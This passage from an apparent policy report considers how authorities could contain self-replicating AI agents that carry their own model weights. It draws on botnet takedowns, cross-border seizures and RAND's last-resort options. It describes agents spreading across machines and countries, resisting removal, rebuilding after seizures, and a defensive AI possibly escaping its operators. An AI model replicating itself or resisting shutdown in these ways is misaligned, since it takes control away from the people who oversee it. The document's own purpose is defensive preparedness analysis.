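An AI company can turn off its own servers but not copies running on other people's machines. METR's finding is therefore reassuring about agents that stay inside the company, but it has little bearing on a weight-carrying agent that has already spread. Air and colleagues point out that stopping such an agent means disabling every copy.

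### Removing malware from private machines

When nobody can cut the copies off, authorities may want to delete them from machines whose owners don't know about the infection. US courts have allowed this several times. One of the best-documented cases involved PlugX, a program that hackers sponsored by the Chinese government used to control other people's computers and steal information.

The French security company Sekoia discovered a server controlling PlugX in September 2023, and French police had taken over the control system by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX had a command that made it delete itself. The FBI tested this command to make sure it didn't affect the computers' normal functions or collect the contents of owners' files. Starting in August 2024, the FBI obtained nine warrants to send the command to infected computers in the United States.

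The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, 16 months after Sekoia found the server. The Justice Department says the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, and that the FBI was notifying owners through their internet providers. CyberScoop reports that French investigators had identified a botnet of several million devices worldwide. The US operation covered only a tiny part of that botnet, though other countries could run their own clean-ups.

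Such an operation would be far too slow against most of the agents considered here. Even an agent that doubled every three days could reach 10,000 machines in about 40 days. PlugX also had a built-in removal command, which a replicating agent might lack.

In April 2026, the FBI showed that it could repair machines without such a command. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings of thousands of home and office routers so that it could intercept their traffic. The FBI wrote its own commands to restore the settings on routers in the United States and block the way the attackers had first got in. The Justice Department said that the FBI had tested the commands extensively on the affected models and that owners could reverse the changes by resetting their routers.

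Testing would be harder if the agent had installed itself differently on many kinds of machine. Investigators would also have to distinguish the agent's files from the owner's. On a server used for AI, deleting the weights of a popular model could destroy a copy the owner had installed for legitimate work.

Botnet operators may also fight back. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes an operation against a Chinese state-sponsored botnet of more than 200,000 devices, whose operators tried to stop the FBI and failed. An agent with administrator control could resist removal on each machine, even if nobody was directing it.

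### Borders

The warrants for PlugX and the routers covered only machines in the United States. Palisade's chain crossed four countries in less than three hours, and courts in all four might have had to approve a similar clean-up. But the four machines belonged to only three cloud companies, which could probably have shut them down faster under their own terms of service. A shutdown would have been much harder if the agent had captured home computers or servers owned by many different organisations.

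Police can reach more machines by seizing the servers and web addresses that control them. In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The US part of the operation seized servers and web domains registered in the country. Such seizures, like the Conficker group's work, can disrupt control of the devices without cleaning them.

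Operators can also rebuild what police have seized. Authorities from eight countries took down the servers of the Emotet botnet in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. A replicating agent could do some of this rebuilding without its operator if enough copies still had a working model.

### Last-resort global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research institute RAND, examined what a government might do if an AI had spread around the world and posed an immediate, catastrophic threat. It considered three measures that a country could in principle take quickly and alone: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that the study found none of them reliable, and that all carried great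 uncertainty and a risk of severe collateral damage.

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. The pulse could also disable hospitals, power grids and the communications needed to organise a response. It would certainly cause damage, but it might not contain the agent, because many copies could survive outside the affected area or on protected equipment.

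Shutting down the internet would halt most spread between sites and cut agents off from any models they access remotely. However, the internet has many alternative routes, and 112.ua's *How to Stop a Rampant AI* reports that this redundancy could make a complete shutdown practically impossible. Copies that carry their own model weights could keep running offline and resume spreading when the connection returned. A shutdown would also make it hard for defenders to send out patches and instructions, as administrators found when they cut their mail links during the Morris worm outbreak.

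A defensive AI could target the rogue agent more precisely. But if it had to enter other people's machines and spread by itself, it would resemble Welchia, a worm written to remove Blaster that slowed the US Navy's network. Such an AI might also escape its operators' control. An AI that helps staff find copies on networks they already manage would pose less of this risk, though it couldn't reach machines elsewhere.

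These options are for an extreme emergency, and the agents tested so far don't come close to justifying the first two. For an agent that relies on a few model providers, closing its accounts would do far less harm and probably work better.

### Who would coordinate a response

Governments and companies already have much of what they need for a joint response, because they use it against botnets. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes a November operation that removed malicious software from over 100 servers. The software had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and helped criminals attack at least 44 US victims with ransomware. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, worked with internet providers and computer emergency response teams to find infected systems and notify their owners. It did the same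 when authorities in four countries acted against the Sality botnet's web addresses.

Containing a replicating agent would require a wider group. AI companies would have to recognise the same agent in their traffic, cloud companies would have to find the servers it rents, and both would have to act before it could switch to another service. During the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI and Hugging Face at first dealt with the same agents separately, which suggests that AI companies weren't ready for this kind of coordination.

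Governments would also need to know who was behind the outbreak. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. A government might ask another country for help against an agent that had escaped from a company, but treat the same attack as a hostile act if that country had launched it.

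The Conficker review recommends several preparations that would also be useful in an AI outbreak. Experts should have an official channel for alerting the government instead of relying on personal contacts. Volunteers need a small paid staff to keep track of the work, and companies should agree early on how they will share data. For AI agents, companies would also need to agree on how much evidence justifies closing an account, since closing one by mistake could stop a legitimate customer's business.

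A long response also needs funding. Shortly before Conficker appeared, the security company FireEye kept another botnet, Srizbi, out of its operators' control for about two weeks by registering its control addresses. FireEye couldn't afford to continue, and the operators regained control. The Conficker group lasted longer partly because ICANN, which oversees the internet's naming system, waived its fees. Even so, some national registries later stopped helping because of the time and money required.
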